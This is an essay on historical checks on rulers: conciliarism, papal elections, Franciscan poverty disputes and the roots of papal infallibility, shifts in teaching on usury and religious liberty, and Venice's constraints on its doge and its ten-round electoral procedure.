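*Haec Sancta* is the best-known statement of conciliarism, the doctrine that a general council of the Church can, at least in some cases, judge and bind a pope. The council declared that it held its power "immediately from Christ" and that everyone, including a pope, therefore had to obey it on faith, ending the schism and the general reform of the Church. Under the decree, people owed the same obedience to any other lawful general council, and anyone who stubbornly refused, whatever their rank, could be punished.

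Lawyers and theologians had already developed arguments that supporters of councils could use. In the 1330s, the English philosopher William of Ockham argued that a papal summons did not by itself make an assembly a general council (Miethke 2016, *Via concilii*). Its members had to carry the authority of the different parts of Christendom and meet to deal with the common good. Supporters of councils also relied on the maxim that what touches all, all must approve, which came from a law the emperor Justinian issued in 531 about several guardians managing one child's property. They were using the Roman law of guardianship to limit an authority that Leo had based on the Roman law of inheritance.

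The decree *Frequens*, of 9 October 1417, was meant to ensure that councils met. The next one had to follow five years after Constance closed, another seven years after that one ended, and then one every ten years for ever, so that a council would always be either sitting or scheduled. A pope could bring a meeting forward on the cardinals' advice but could never postpone it. Before each council ended, he had to name the place of the next with the council's consent, and if he failed to, the council would name it. McNally calculates that the timetable would have produced thirteen councils before the Council of Trent met in 1545.

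The Council of Constance claimed the power to judge popes, but it gave the new pope a share in writing the rules by which he could be judged. Its list of reforms for him to carry out with the council included how, and for what reasons, a pope could be corrected or deposed. The council closed in April 1418 without settling a procedure.

### How the popes escaped

Martin V kept to the timetable reluctantly. The council due in 1423 opened at Pavia, moved to Siena because of plague, drew few bishops and ended early. He called the next one for Basel in 1431 but died before it began.

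Martin V's successor, Eugenius IV, ordered the Council of Basel to dissolve within months of its opening. The members refused, relying on *Haec Sancta*, and at the end of 1433 Eugenius recognised the council. This was the high point of the councils' power. In 1435 Basel abolished the annates, payments that new holders of church offices owed to the papal court.

The Byzantine emperor needed Western help against the Ottoman Turks and was willing to discuss reuniting the Greek and Latin Churches. Eugenius took the opportunity to move the council to Ferrara, in Italy, in 1437 to meet him. The Greeks and a minority from Basel went there. The majority stayed behind, deposed Eugenius in 1439 and elected the Duke of Savoy as Felix V. His election started a schism like the one Constance had earned its authority by ending. Few rulers recognised Felix. He resigned in 1449 and the council disbanded.

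Pius II, who had once worked for the council at Basel and as secretary to Felix V, issued the bull *Execrabilis* in 1460. It forbade appeals from a pope to a future council. Pius argued that such an appeal went to a judge who did not exist, and that nobody knew when one would. *Frequens* had been meant to fix the dates of councils in advance, but by 1460 popes were no longer following it.

The idea that a council has authority over a pope survived the ban on appeals to councils. Martin Luther appealed to a general council in 1518, and the French clergy endorsed the decrees of Constance in 1682. The First Vatican Council rejected the idea in 1870, ruling that nobody may appeal from a pope to a council as if to a higher authority. It defined papal infallibility too, which also limits what later popes can undo.

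One reason for the failure is that a council existed only while it was meeting. The papacy had judges, clerks and an income all year round, and when a pope died the cardinals replaced him. The council had no staff between sessions, and the duty to convene the next one lay mainly with the pope, whom it was supposed to check. If he let the date pass, no official had the job of noticing, and no members were in session to object.

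Basel tried to overcome this by sitting for eighteen years, running its own courts and chancery, and raising its own money. As a result, it came to resemble a second papal court, and it needed revenue while promising churches that they would pay less. McNally points out that frequent councils would also have taken bishops away from the care of their people.

Basel had staff and some income but still lost, so the attitude of kings probably mattered more. Sigismund had held Constance together after John fled. Europe's rulers had wanted one pope, and after 1417 they had one they could bargain with. Eugenius and his successors offered several of them agreements over church appointments and taxes in their own lands. These were worth more to a king than general reform.

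### The argument over Haec Sancta

The decree is awkward for Catholic theologians because every pope since 1417 owes his position to the council that passed it. The encyclopedia article *Haec Sancta*, by T. Early, reports that the standard Catholic view has been that the decree was not valid or universally binding, but adds that Martin V's election depended on the council's legitimacy.

One way to treat *Haec Sancta* as void but Martin V's election in 1417 as valid is to say that Constance became a true council only on 4 July 1415, when Gregory XII summoned it. The decree had passed three months earlier. This argument gives great weight to a ceremony that the members regarded as a courtesy. Martin himself had belonged to John XXIII's party and had fled Constance with him. The Jesuit historian Joseph Gill reached a similar result by denying the legitimacy of the April session, which had acted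 without a pope's confirmation.

Hubert Jedin, a historian of church councils, treated the decree as an emergency measure that lapsed when the crisis passed. Miethke partly supports this reading by showing how closely the text followed from John's flight. The wording is harder to reconcile with it, because it extends the duty of obedience to any other lawful general council. Two years later, the council's members also set a permanent timetable for such councils.

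The theologian Hans Küng thought the decree was permanently binding, and that the council neither needed papal approval nor asked for it. The historian Francis Oakley also defended its validity, and complained that later Catholic writers had suppressed the memory of the conciliar tradition. Another historian, Paul De Vooght, tried to show that Martin had approved the decree. At the council's last session, Martin endorsed whatever it had done "in a conciliar manner" on matters of faith. He also required people suspected of following the condemned preacher Jan Hus to accept what Constance had approved. He did not mention *Haec Sancta* in either statement, and scholars have argued over both ever since.

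McNally's own view fits the text best. He reads the decree as a law rather than a statement of doctrine, but one meant for every future crisis that might divide the papacy. A general council ordinarily includes the pope, so its decrees bind him as decrees he helped make. The conflict arises only when there is no undisputed pope.

The Church today has no agreed procedure for such a crisis. Under its law, nobody may judge the pope. The law also refers to special rules for when a pope becomes wholly unable to govern, but no pope has issued any. According to Early, some scholars think *Haec Sancta* would allow a council to act if a pope became mentally ill or fell under the control of a political power.

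### From 2013 to 2025

On 11 February 2013 Benedict XVI announced that he would resign at the end of the month, the first pope to do so since Gregory XII. Church law requires a resignation to be free and properly announced, but it doesn't require anyone to accept it. A few Catholics insisted that Benedict was still pope. They had no effect because Benedict and every cardinal acknowledged his successor, Francis, whereas in 1378 the cardinals had led the revolt.

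Popes have also kept adjusting the voting rules. In 1996 John Paul II allowed a conclave deadlocked after about thirty ballots to elect a pope by simple majority. A bare majority could then have won by holding out that long, and in 2007 Benedict XVI restored the two-thirds rule for every ballot.

Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025. The conclave opened on 7 May, and the next day, on the fourth ballot, it elected Robert Prevost, who became Leo XIV. Of the 133 cardinals who voted, Francis had appointed 108, or 81 per cent. The rules set a maximum of 120 electors, but before the conclave the cardinals declared that Francis had waived the limit by appointing cardinals beyond it.

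A candidate needed 89 votes. Francis's appointees could have elected a pope on their own, and the 25 electors appointed by earlier popes were too few to block one. John Paul II, who reigned for twenty-six years, had appointed an even larger share, 113 of the 115 electors in 2005. Benedict, who reigned for less than eight, had appointed 67 of the 115 in 2013. Cardinals lose their vote at eighty, so a pope who reigns long enough will appoint nearly all the electors of his successor.

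Appointing the cardinals who will elect his successor gives a pope much less control than a king has when he names an heir in his will. The ballot is secret, the pope is dead or retired when it takes place, and the cardinals keep their rank however they vote. Even cardinals who share his views may disagree about which of them matters most. In 2005 the cardinals elected Joseph Ratzinger (Benedict XVI), John Paul II's close collaborator for over twenty years. In 2013 cardinals who had all been appointed by John Paul or Benedict chose Francis, who took the Church in a noticeably different direction.

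The stronger effect is to keep everyone else out. Roman nobles and the people of the city lost their part in elections in the Middle Ages. Catholic monarchs claimed a veto over candidates until Pius X banned the practice in 1904, a year after Austria had used it. Since then popes have appointed all the electors, who in practice have always chosen one of themselves. No outside ruler can now capture a papal election as the Tusculum family did in 1058. But if a pope and his appointees share a mistake, nobody else has a vote to correct it.

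The cardinals' independence also depends on whether they know one another. In June 2026 Leo XIV held his second extraordinary consistory in six months, a general meeting of the cardinals with the pope. Arocho Esteves (2026), in *Extraordinary consistory signals Pope Leo’s push to work with cardinals*, reports that the cardinals had asked for more collaboration during their discussions before the 2025 conclave. Cardinal Jean-Paul Vesco of Algiers told Mares (2026), in *Cardinals say at consistory, ‘we’re starting to get to know each other’*, that "for years and years the cardinals didn't know each other". They meet this way only when a pope calls them.

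## How the Catholic Church changed its teaching and how Franciscans tried to bind later popes

Councils proved a weak check on popes, partly because somebody had to call them. In the 1320s, about ninety years before the Council of Constance, a group of Franciscan friars tried to bind popes without a council by arguing that no pope could revoke what an earlier pope had defined as true. They lost, but the historian Brian Tierney thinks the doctrine of papal infallibility grew out of their argument. The friars were also defending their founder's way of life, which popes had by then been interpreting for nearly a century.

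### Francis's Rule and Testament

Francis of Assisi wanted his friars to live by work and begging, without the estates that supported older monasteries. *The Rule of the Franciscan Order*, which Pope Honorius III confirmed in 1223, forbade them to receive money, even through an intermediary, or to take any house, place or thing as their own.

Shortly before he died in October 1226, Francis dictated *The Testament of St. Francis* to protect the Rule. He ordered the heads of the order to add nothing and remove nothing, and to read both texts aloud at their meetings. He forbade glosses, the explanatory notes that medieval scholars wrote around important texts, and he forbade anyone to say "This is what it means." He also told the friars never to ask Rome for letters securing them a church or shielding them from persecution. If a town refused them, they should go to another.

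Francis himself had undermined this plan in the first chapter of the Rule, where he promised obedience to Pope Honorius and to every lawful pope after him. His friars therefore answered to popes who could overrule him.

In 1230, four years after Francis dictated his Testament, the leaders of his order asked Pope Gregory IX whether it bound them. The order was growing quickly, and its preachers and students needed books and buildings. Gregory had been Bishop of Ostia when Francis dictated the Testament, and Francis had told the friars to deliver anyone who wanted to change the Rule to the holder of that post. In *Quo elongati*, Gregory told them they could disregard the Testament. He reasoned that Francis had issued it without the consent of the brothers, and above all of the ministers who led them, and that Francis could not bind the next head of the order because "an equal lacks authority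 over another equal". Gregory added that he knew what Francis had intended, because he had been his friend and had stood by him while he wrote the Rule.

Gregory kept the ban on property for both individual friars and the order, but let the order use books and equipment. He also let friars send a donor to an agent who would hold money and pay the friars' bills, on the theory that the agent acted for the donor and not for them. Whether this rescued the order from rigidity or began its drift from its mission depends on what one thinks Francis was founding. By the early 1240s the friars themselves were legislating against their oversized buildings and showy windows, paintings and columns, according to a summary on the Capuchin website Capdox.

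### Eating bread without owning it

Nicholas III, who had been the Franciscans' protector as a cardinal, tried to settle the order's legal position for good. In *Exiit qui seminat* (1279), he distinguished five relations a person can have to a thing: ownership, possession, usufruct (the right to enjoy what belongs to someone else), the right of using, and "simple use of fact". A friar with simple use of fact eats the bread or reads the book but has no claim to it that he could enforce in court. Nicholas held that the friars had given up the other four relations and kept this one. The papacy would own their books, movable goods and churches, much as a father owned what his son acquired.

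Nicholas went beyond what the law required and declared that this total renunciation was holy, and that Christ had taught it by word and confirmed it by example. This made the arrangement over who owned the friars' breviaries and other goods depend on a claim about the Gospel.

He then protected his text as Francis had tried to protect the Rule. He forbade anyone, on pain of excommunication, to gloss the text except to explain its grammar, and told the friars to observe it "for all time". In the same document he confirmed that Francis's Testament bound nobody and repeated Gregory's maxim about equals, without considering whether a pope is the equal of the next pope.

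The decree did not end the friars' doubts either. In a 1312 ruling, which SermonIndex reproduces, the Council of Vienne complained that Nicholas's explanation of which commands bound the friars had made the uncertainty worse.

### Olivi's unerring pope

Around 1280 the Franciscan theologian Peter John Olivi asked whether Catholics must obey the pope in faith and morals "as an unerring rule". In *John Peter Olivi and Papal Inerrancy*, Tierney (1985) reconstructs Olivi's answer from an unfinished text. Olivi reasoned that God could not give someone full authority to settle doubts about the faith and also let him err. He believed God had given the pope that authority, so he concluded that a true pope could not err in using it. He applied this only to official teaching on matters essential to the faith, not to a pope's personal opinions.

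Olivi also allowed that a man might be pope "only in name and appearance". His reading of biblical prophecy led him to expect that a false pope would soon attack Franciscan poverty. Everybody agreed that Nicholas III had been a true pope. If true popes cannot err, what Nicholas had declared about Christ's poverty was permanently true, and a successor who denied it would show himself to be a heretic and therefore not a pope.

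### John XXII's answer

John XXII, elected in 1316, was an experienced lawyer and had little patience with the arrangement. In March 1322 he lifted Nicholas's ban on discussing it and collected written opinions from bishops and theologians. That December he gave up the papacy's ownership of the friars' goods, arguing among other things that nobody can use up food or drink without owning it. In November 1323 he issued *Quum inter nonnullos*, which condemned as heresy the opinion that Christ and his disciples had owned nothing and had no right to the things they used.

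His opponents replied with an argument much like Olivi's. They held that the keys of heaven Christ gave Peter were a key of knowledge and a key of power. A pope could change what his predecessors had ordered with the key of power, but never what they had defined in faith and morals with the key of knowledge.

John answered them in *Quia quorundam* (1324). He first attacked the distinction between the key of knowledge and the key of power. He argued that a judge uses knowledge to examine a question but needs power to decide it, just as a person needs light to see a lock but a key to turn it. On this argument, no papal decision could come from knowledge alone, so none could be exempt from revision on that ground.

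John next denied that earlier popes had taught what the friars claimed. Honorius had confirmed the Rule without explaining it. Gregory IX and two later popes had written that "the order" should have the use of things, but John insisted that they must have meant a legal right. He argued that an order is a "represented and imaginary person", which can hold rights but, unlike a real person, cannot eat. He thus used the lawyers' idea of an artificial person to reject the friars' claim to own nothing.

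John's best argument used the friars' own principle that no pope may contradict an earlier one. On their reading, Nicholas had contradicted Gregory and the others by denying the order any right of use, so the principle voided Nicholas's decree, which the friars were relying on. John also pointed out that Innocent III had banned new religious orders in a general council, that later popes had approved many anyway, and that another pope had then dissolved most of those. If popes could depart from a council's decision, they could certainly revise a decree made by one pope alone.

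The order's head, Michael of Cesena, had opposed Olivi's party. He had secured the condemnation of Olivi's writings in 1319 and, according to Kilcullen (1991), handed over some radical friars to the Inquisition, four of whom died at the stake. But he could not accept that Franciscan poverty rested on a heresy. On the night of 26 May 1328 he fled the papal court at Avignon with several companions, including the philosopher William of Ockham, and joined the pope's enemy Ludwig of Bavaria. They maintained that John was a heretic and no longer pope. *Pope John XXII and the Michaelists* (Brunner, 2014) calls John's last reply, issued in November 1329, "long, tedious, and full of repetition". By then most of the order was submitting to superiors who obeyed John.

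### Did infallibility begin as a restraint?

In *Origins of Papal Infallibility*, Tierney (1972) argued that a few dissident Franciscans invented the doctrine because it suited them, and that popes accepted it much later, when it suited them too. He found no convincing evidence of it before the thirteenth century. This is hard to reconcile with the First Vatican Council's claim in 1870 that infallibility was part of a tradition going back to the beginning of Christianity.

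The German scholar Ulrich Horst objected that Olivi had not taught infallibility in the later sense. He argued that Olivi thought only the whole Church was unerring and that the pope derived this quality from it, under certain conditions. Horst also noted that later defenders of infallibility cited Thomas Aquinas, not Olivi. Tierney answered both objections well. Olivi wrote that God, not the Church, gave the pope his authority, and the council of 1870 also attached conditions to infallibility. Its spokesman, Bishop Gasser, told the members that "absolute infallibility belongs only to God". Respectable theologians also had reason not to name a man whose works a pope had censured and whose tomb the authorities had destroyed. That explains the missing citations, but it does not prove that these theologians got the idea from Olivi.

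In *Papal Infallibility*, a long review of Tierney's book, Stickler (1974) disputed Tierney's account of the church lawyers before Olivi. Stickler argued that when these lawyers wrote that a pope could fall into heresy, they meant his private beliefs, not his official teaching. Olivi drew this distinction in 1280, but it is less clear that the earlier lawyers relied on it. In *Reevaluating The Origins of Papal Infallibility*, Kruse (2005) went back to the papal bulls of 1230 to 1329 to reassess Tierney's account of how the popes in the dispute understood their authority.

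Tierney claimed that John resented being called infallible and saw it as a threat to his sovereignty. Heft, in *The Historical Origins of Papal Infallibility*, thinks this misreads John, who accepted that a pope could not change the articles of faith, the commands of scripture or whatever is necessary for salvation. John thought the friars' poverty was a matter of discipline, which any pope may alter. *Quia quorundam* largely supports Heft, since in it John challenged the friars to show where the creeds or the Bible mention simple use of fact. But John had also made it heresy to hold one view of Christ's property, which is hard to justify if the subject has nothing to do with faith. He also called the friars' rule itself "entirely contrary to truth" before denying that it applied to the case.

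### Sovereign or infallible

Whoever is right about John, Tierney's distinction between infallibility and sovereignty holds in general. The blog post *Does Papal Infallibility Actually Weaken Claims to Authority?* (2012) recounts that the conservative writer Joseph de Maistre had called the two "perfectly synonymous". Tierney set out to show that they conflict. A sovereign is free to innovate because he can undo whatever earlier sovereigns did. An infallible ruler cannot undo the decisions of predecessors who were also infallible. He can bind his successors, but he is bound by everyone before him, so each ruler in such a line has less freedom than the last.

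In practice, papal infallibility has done little to bind later popes. By general agreement, popes have used the power to make infallible rulings only once since 1870, when Pius XII defined the Assumption of Mary in 1950. Tierney observed that most theologians would not count a ruling as infallible if it tried to settle a keenly disputed issue, because they expect a consensus to exist first. Infallible rulings therefore restrain popes mainly on questions where nobody wants to change the teaching. Tierney thought the doctrine had also weakened everything else a pope teaches, since ordinary Catholics suspect that if he were really sure, he would "make it infallible".

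This left popes and councils free to change a great deal. They changed the Church's teaching on lending and religious freedom, and both times maintained that the underlying doctrine had stayed the same.

### Usury from the medieval bans to the 1830s

Usury now means charging too much interest, but in the Middle Ages it meant charging any interest at all. Like John XXII's argument against the friars, the argument against usury started from the premise that nobody can separate the use of a consumable thing from its ownership. Aquinas reasoned that a borrower uses money by spending it, as he uses wine by drinking it, so a lender who asks for both his money back and a fee for its use is selling the same thing twice.

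The Church punished usury severely. In 1274 the Second Council of Lyon told communities to expel foreign moneylenders within three months and refused Christian burial to notorious usurers until they or their heirs had made restitution. The papal court revised these decrees, among others, after the council, according to Una Voce Canada's *Second Council of Lyons* (2017). In 1312 the Council of Vienne ordered that anyone who stubbornly maintained that usury was not a sin be punished as a heretic.

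Lenders and theologians worked out exceptions. A lender could ask for compensation if the loan caused him a loss, for example because he had to borrow elsewhere. Aquinas allowed this but refused compensation for profits the lender might have made, reasoning that a lender could not sell what he did not yet have. Later theologians accepted compensation for lost profits too. People could also buy an annuity or invest as partners, since neither contract was technically a loan.

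In 1745, after a dispute over a public loan at Verona, Benedict XIV restated the rule to the bishops of Italy in the encyclical *Vix pervenit*. He wrote that a lender commits usury if he claims more than he lent on the basis of the loan itself. He rejected the excuses that the gain was moderate, or that the borrower was rich and would put the money to profitable use. But he accepted that a lender might have a valid reason outside the loan contract for asking more.

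By the nineteenth century ordinary Catholics held bonds and bank deposits, and confessors did not know what to tell them. In 1830 the Bishop of Rennes asked Rome about priests who absolved people for taking interest at the rate the civil law allowed. The Holy Office, the papal department for doctrine, replied that nobody should trouble these priests. It gave similar replies during the decade, usually on condition that the lenders would obey if the Holy See ever ruled against them, which it never did. The 1917 code of church law kept the principle that a loan in itself earns nothing, but in the same canon permitted interest at the legal rate.

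### Newman's tests

John Henry Newman's *An Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine* is the best-known attempt to distinguish a doctrine's development from its decay. Newman, an Anglican priest and Oxford scholar, wrote it in 1845 while he was deciding to become a Catholic. He needed to explain why the Catholic Church of his day taught so much that the early Church apparently had not. He answered that an idea unfolds over time, as a young animal grows into an adult that looks different but belongs to the same species.

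Newman proposed seven tests to distinguish growth from corruption, since both involve change. He called them "notes" in the 1878 edition. A genuine development preserves the idea's basic type, keeps the same principles, and can absorb outside material without losing its identity. It follows logically from what came before, and hints of it appear long before the full version. It conserves what earlier generations had established. It also stays vigorous for a long time, whereas Newman expected corruption either to kill an idea quickly or to leave it in slow decay.

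The usury doctrine does well on *logical sequence*, since each step follows fairly well from the one before. If a lender may recover a loss, it is reasonable to let him recover a profit he gave up by lending. Once anyone with savings can invest them, nearly every lender gives up some profit. Requiring each lender to prove the amount would be tedious, so a standard rate fixed by law is a reasonable substitute. This last step, however, permits by default what the medieval councils had punished.

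*Early anticipation* also favours the change, since churchmen discussed compensation for losses in the thirteenth century. But they meant it for exceptional cases, and such hints are easy to find in hindsight.

Whether the Church's teaching on lending shows *continuity of principles* depends on which principle one picks. The principle that a lender must not take more than he is owed survived, and only the calculation of what he is owed has changed. But the idea that money lent is money sold and can earn nothing survives only in the wording of a canon that allows the earnings anyway. The same problem arises in judging the ferry wardens who spent their founder's rents on a toll-free bridge.

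The change in teaching on usury has most trouble with Newman's test of *conservative action on the past*. Newman thought a development should protect earlier advances in doctrine and that a corruption starts to undo them. Medieval churchmen built up a body of law that made lenders repay their profits, denied them Christian burial and taught them to feel guilty for even hoping to profit. By 1917 none of this applied to someone with an ordinary savings account.

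John T. Noonan, an American legal historian and later a federal judge, reversed his view on whether the Church had changed its teaching on usury. In *The Scholastic Analysis of Usury* (1957) he concluded that the strict doctrine had not changed. It held only that profit on a loan without a just title is sinful, and what counted as a just title had always been open to debate. By the 1990s he thought the teaching had changed, because popes, councils and theologians had for centuries treated any profit sought from a loan as a mortal sin, and their successors did not.

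Defenders of Noonan's earlier view reply that the economy changed and the rule did not, because a loan to a hungry peasant and a deposit in a bank are different acts even if both are called loans. This explains much of the history, but not the change between 1745 and 1830. Benedict XIV had already considered loans at moderate interest to rich merchants for profitable trade, and he ruled that none of those features excused the lender. After the 1830 reply to Rennes, a confessor could absolve the same lender on the strength of the civil law alone. Noonan's later view is better supported on what Catholics were told to do, though the formula he defended in 1957 did survive.

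### Religious liberty from 1864 to 1965

The change on religious liberty was faster and much harder to describe as a change in circumstances. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council required secular rulers to swear that they would try to "exterminate" heretics from their lands. Pius IX no longer asked for that in 1864, but his *Syllabus of Errors*, a list of eighty condemned propositions, still condemned the idea that Catholicism should no longer be the only religion of the state. It also condemned approval of Catholic countries that let immigrants worship publicly in their own way.

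On 7 December 1965 the Second Vatican Council adopted *Dignitatis humanae* by 2,308 votes to 70. It declared that every person has a right to religious freedom and that nobody should be forced to act against his beliefs or, within due limits, kept from acting on them. The bishops added that they were leaving intact the traditional doctrine on the duty of individuals and societies towards the true religion. John Courtney Murray, the American Jesuit who drafted much of it, admitted that theologians still had to explain how the Church had moved from the *Syllabus of Errors* to the declaration.

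Tierney thought no explanation could make the teaching of 1965 a development of the teaching of 1215. He wrote that if one council's morality is true, the other's is false. Historians could explain why each generation believed what it did, but the contradiction would remain.

Catholics who deny the contradiction have two main replies. Benedict XVI argued in 2005 that the Church had changed its judgments about particular circumstances but not its principles. On this view, Pius IX was condemning liberal states that treated all religions as equally true. The philosopher Thomas Pink argues more narrowly that the Church always claimed the authority to coerce its own baptised members, and used rulers as its agents. On his reading, the council denied that the state has any such authority of its own but did not change the Church's claim.

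Pink's reading keeps the Church's teaching consistent, but most bishops of 1965 would probably have rejected what it implies. Benedict's reading has some historical support, because medieval theologians taught that nobody could be forced to become a Christian. But they did not apply this to people who had left the faith after baptism, as the heretics of 1215 had.

### The institution as judge of its own drift

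Newman did not think his tests could settle such cases. He called them "instruments rather than warrants of right decisions", and argued that a developing religion needs an infallible authority to say which developments are sound. For Catholics, this authority is the Church, acting through its popes and councils. On 1 November 2025 Leo XIV named Newman a Doctor of the Church, a title the Church gives to writers whose teaching it considers especially valuable.

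But the authority Newman wanted is also the party under suspicion. Gregory IX decided what Francis had meant. John XXII decided whether Nicholas III had defined anything, and whether the friars who disagreed were heretics. The French archbishop Marcel Lefebvre concluded, as Tierney had, that *Dignitatis humanae* contradicted earlier teaching, and in 1985 he sent the Vatican a long list of doubts. Its doctrinal office, under the future Benedict XVI, defended the declaration in its reply two years later. These judges may have been right, but each was ruling on the conduct of his own institution. The losers could not appeal to anyone else, whereas a donor's heirs who think a charity has ignored its deed can at least try a court.

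After fleeing Avignon, Ockham proposed to do without such a judge. In Kilcullen's account, he held that any part of the Church could fall into error, including popes, general councils and the majority of Catholics. This disputes Tierney's picture of him as an early champion of papal infallibility. Ockham thought Christ had promised only that the whole Church would never err at once. The truth might therefore survive in a single person, and an uneducated layman was not a heretic merely for refusing to give way to a bishop. Ockham died excommunicated in 1347. His theory protects a lone dissenter who is right, but it gives others no reliable way to tell him from one who is wrong, and Lefebvre could have invoked it as easily as Michael of Cesena.

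## The Venetian Republic, its long stability and its closed ruling class

The *doge*, the Venetian Republic's head of state, did not appoint the men who elected him, whereas the cardinals who elect a pope owe their places to earlier popes. He held office for life, but his electors made him swear to a list of things he could not do, and the rules grew tighter with almost every new doge. Many Europeans thought this the most stable government they knew of. From 1297, however, the men who controlled the doge also began to make their own seats hereditary.

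### How old the republic was

By tradition the Venetians elected their first doge, Paolo Lucio Anafesto, in 697, eleven centuries before the republic ended on 12 May 1797. The starting date is mostly legend. In 697 Venice belonged to the Byzantine Empire, and if Anafesto existed, the emperor's governor at Ravenna may have appointed him. The first doge the Venetians chose for themselves was probably Orso Ipato, in 726. The next few centuries are also poorly documented. The economists Puga and Trefler note in *International Trade and Institutional Change* (2014) that for most of the period from 810 to 1032 the only contemporary source is a chronicle from about 1008.

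Later starting dates are more reliable. The Byzantines first recognised an elected doge in 810, which gives the republic 987 years. The Great Council, the assembly that became the source of all political authority, dates from about 1172 and lasted about 625 years. Venice's famous procedure for electing a doge dates from 1268 and lasted 529 years. These are remarkably long spans for political arrangements, but no single constitution lasted a thousand years.

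### The ban on hereditary princes

Venice had no charter stating its purpose. For its first few centuries, the dogeship looked much like a monarchy. Every doge between 810 and 1032 was related to another doge, and most came from three families. Doges were often murdered or forced out, but while in office they had powers that no other Venetian had.

The last of the three dynasties fell because of a quarrel over church posts. Otto Orseolo, who had succeeded his father in 1009, made one brother head of the Venetian church and another a bishop. In 1026 he blocked a member of the Flabanico family from a bishopric, and Domenico Flabanico, a rich silk merchant, led a revolt that drove Otto out. Flabanico became doge in 1032. From then on a doge could not appoint his successor, and he had to consult two judges and accept their decisions. Puga and Trefler point out that neither principle was new,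 but later doges, unlike earlier ones, obeyed them.

They attribute this to trade, which had made many more Venetians rich enough to insist. Endorsing one of the doge's documents showed that a person had gained social standing. Sixty-five people endorsed one in 960, and 128 endorsed another in 982. On average, more than half the endorsers in this period came from families that do not appear in any earlier Venetian document.

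The Michiel family then nearly founded a fourth dynasty, holding the office of doge for 53 of the 75 years before 1171. In that year the Byzantine emperor seized about 10,000 Venetians living in his empire. Doge Vitale Michiel II took a fleet to free them but failed, and a mob killed him when he returned in May 1172. After his death, the leading merchants set up the Great Council, which took over much of the popular assembly's role in choosing a doge.

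These events suggest that the republic's working purpose was to prevent any family from owning the dogeship. The Venetians adopted this purpose only after living under three dynasties. It is a better test of the republic than the vaguer aim of keeping the islanders safe, because one successful dynasty after 1172 would have shown that Venice had failed.

### Keeping a doge in his place

A new doge swore a public oath, the *promissione*, that listed what he could not do, such as take state property or preside over a case against himself. The Great Council added to the list at each vacancy, when there was no doge to object. By 1192, according to the historian Thomas Madden, a doge could do almost nothing without the council's approval. Unlike the popes who broke the oaths they had sworn before their elections, a doge worked every day beside six councillors elected by the Great Council and could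 make no important decision without them.

A ruler who serves for life is hard to punish, so from 1501 the Venetians judged each doge after his death. Three inquisitors examined his conduct in office, and if they found that he had broken his oath, they could fine his heirs, the people he would have been most tempted to enrich.

The *Signoria* consisted of the doge, his six councillors and the three heads of the Council of Forty, the republic's highest court. When a doge died, the ceremony included the words "the Doge is dead, but not the Signoria", and the government wore no mourning. The other members of the Signoria went on working, so Venice did not need the second, undying body that English lawyers had to imagine for their king.

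Most of these officials served short terms. From 1380, six senior ministers, the *savi grandi*, prepared the government's business. Each served for six months and then had to wait another six before he could hold the post again. They took office three at a time, so three always knew what the government was doing.

The Council of Ten, the harshest of the republic's councils, began as a temporary emergency measure. In June 1310 armed rebels converged on St Mark's Square, but an informer had given them away and a storm kept their columns from meeting. A few weeks later the government created the Ten to hunt down the rebels' supporters. The council had its own police by 1319 and became permanent in the 1330s. Its members came to serve for a year at a time, though in the fourteenth century as few as twenty families controlled it. In 1355 Doge Marino Falier plotted to overthrow the Great Council,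 and the Ten had him beheaded. A century later they forced another doge, Francesco Foscari, to resign. The ban on princes thus came to depend partly on a secretive court that took whatever powers it thought it needed.

### Electing a doge in ten rounds

In 1178 the Venetians chose four men, who chose forty electors, who elected the doge by a majority. In 1229 the forty split evenly and had to draw lots, so the Venetians added a forty-first elector. The procedure of 1268, which Ruggero Zorzi designed alone or with others, kept the forty-one but made them almost impossible to predict. It began with every member of the Great Council aged thirty or over, and alternated between drawing lots and voting.

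| Round | Who took part | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Great Council | Lot | 30 men |
| 2 | The 30 | Lot | 9 |
| 3 | The 9 | Vote, 7 approvals for each man | 40 |
| 4 | The 40 | Lot | 12 |
| 5 | The 12 | Vote, 9 approvals for each man | 25 |
| 6 | The 25 | Lot | 9 |
| 7 | The 9 | Vote, 7 approvals for each man | 45 |
| 8 | The 45 | Lot | 11 |
| 9 | The 11 | Vote, 9 approvals for each man | 41 |
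| 10 | The 41 | Vote, 25 approvals | The doge |

No family could have two members on the same committee, and a nominee's relatives could not vote on him.

If the whole council had voted, the largest faction would have won every time, and a rich candidate would have known whom to bribe. A lottery alone would have stopped the bribery but might have left the choice to men whom nobody respected. By combining the two, the Venetians kept the final electors unpredictable while making sure that other nobles had approved them. This explains why they used both a lottery and a vote, but not why they repeated the process so many times.

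In *Electing the Doge of Venice*, Mowbray and Gollmann (2007) studied the repetition mathematically. As computer scientists, they were interested in how a network of computers can choose a leader when an attacker may control some of them. They imagined a council of 480 divided into two loyal factions, each backing its own candidate, and calculated how often the smaller faction would win.

In their model, the outcome depends almost entirely on the nine men left after the second round. If each faction has at least 43 members, a faction that holds seven of the nine places is certain to win, because it can fill each later committee with its supporters. Its chance is about 80 per cent with six places, 61 per cent with five, 39 per cent with four and 20 per cent with three, and it cannot win with fewer. On these figures, a faction with 40 per cent of a large council would win about one election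 in three.

Giving minorities a chance of winning also changed what bribery could achieve. Under simple majority voting, anyone who buys slightly more than half the voters is sure to win. In Venice, a candidate who had bought 60 per cent would still have lost about a third of the time. But the protocol made corruption cheaper for anyone willing to settle for a small chance of winning, because buying a minority of the voters gives no chance under majority rule. The council's rival families probably wanted a system in which a strong faction could lose and a weak one had some chance.

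The high approval thresholds also forced factions to bargain. If neither side had the seven votes needed on a committee of nine, they had to agree on names to proceed. A faction with 138 of the 480 members, or 29 per cent, was more likely than not to win enough seats on a committee to block the other side. Molinari (2018), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, notes that such a system works only if people are willing to make deals, and that Genoa, a similar republic with fiercer clans, more than once had to call in an outside power to keep order.

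Mowbray and Gollmann found that each extra pair of rounds helped minorities less than the one before, and that going from ten rounds to twelve would have made little difference. A simpler seven-round version gives almost the same results as the original. They suspect the rest of the complexity was "security theatre", a long public ritual in which the nobles showed each other that they took the choice seriously and would accept the outcome.

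The model leaves out that real electors changed their minds, belonged to more than two factions and made deals. In 1423 Francesco Foscari went from 17 of the 41 votes on the ninth ballot to 26 on the tenth. People claimed that his supporters had been voting for a man nobody wanted, to frighten others into backing Foscari, and had then switched together. The lottery was also open to rigging. After 1328, the youngest of the doge's councillors prayed at St Mark's on election day, and the first boy he saw afterwards drew the lots. A faction could have trained a boy and sent him to stand there.

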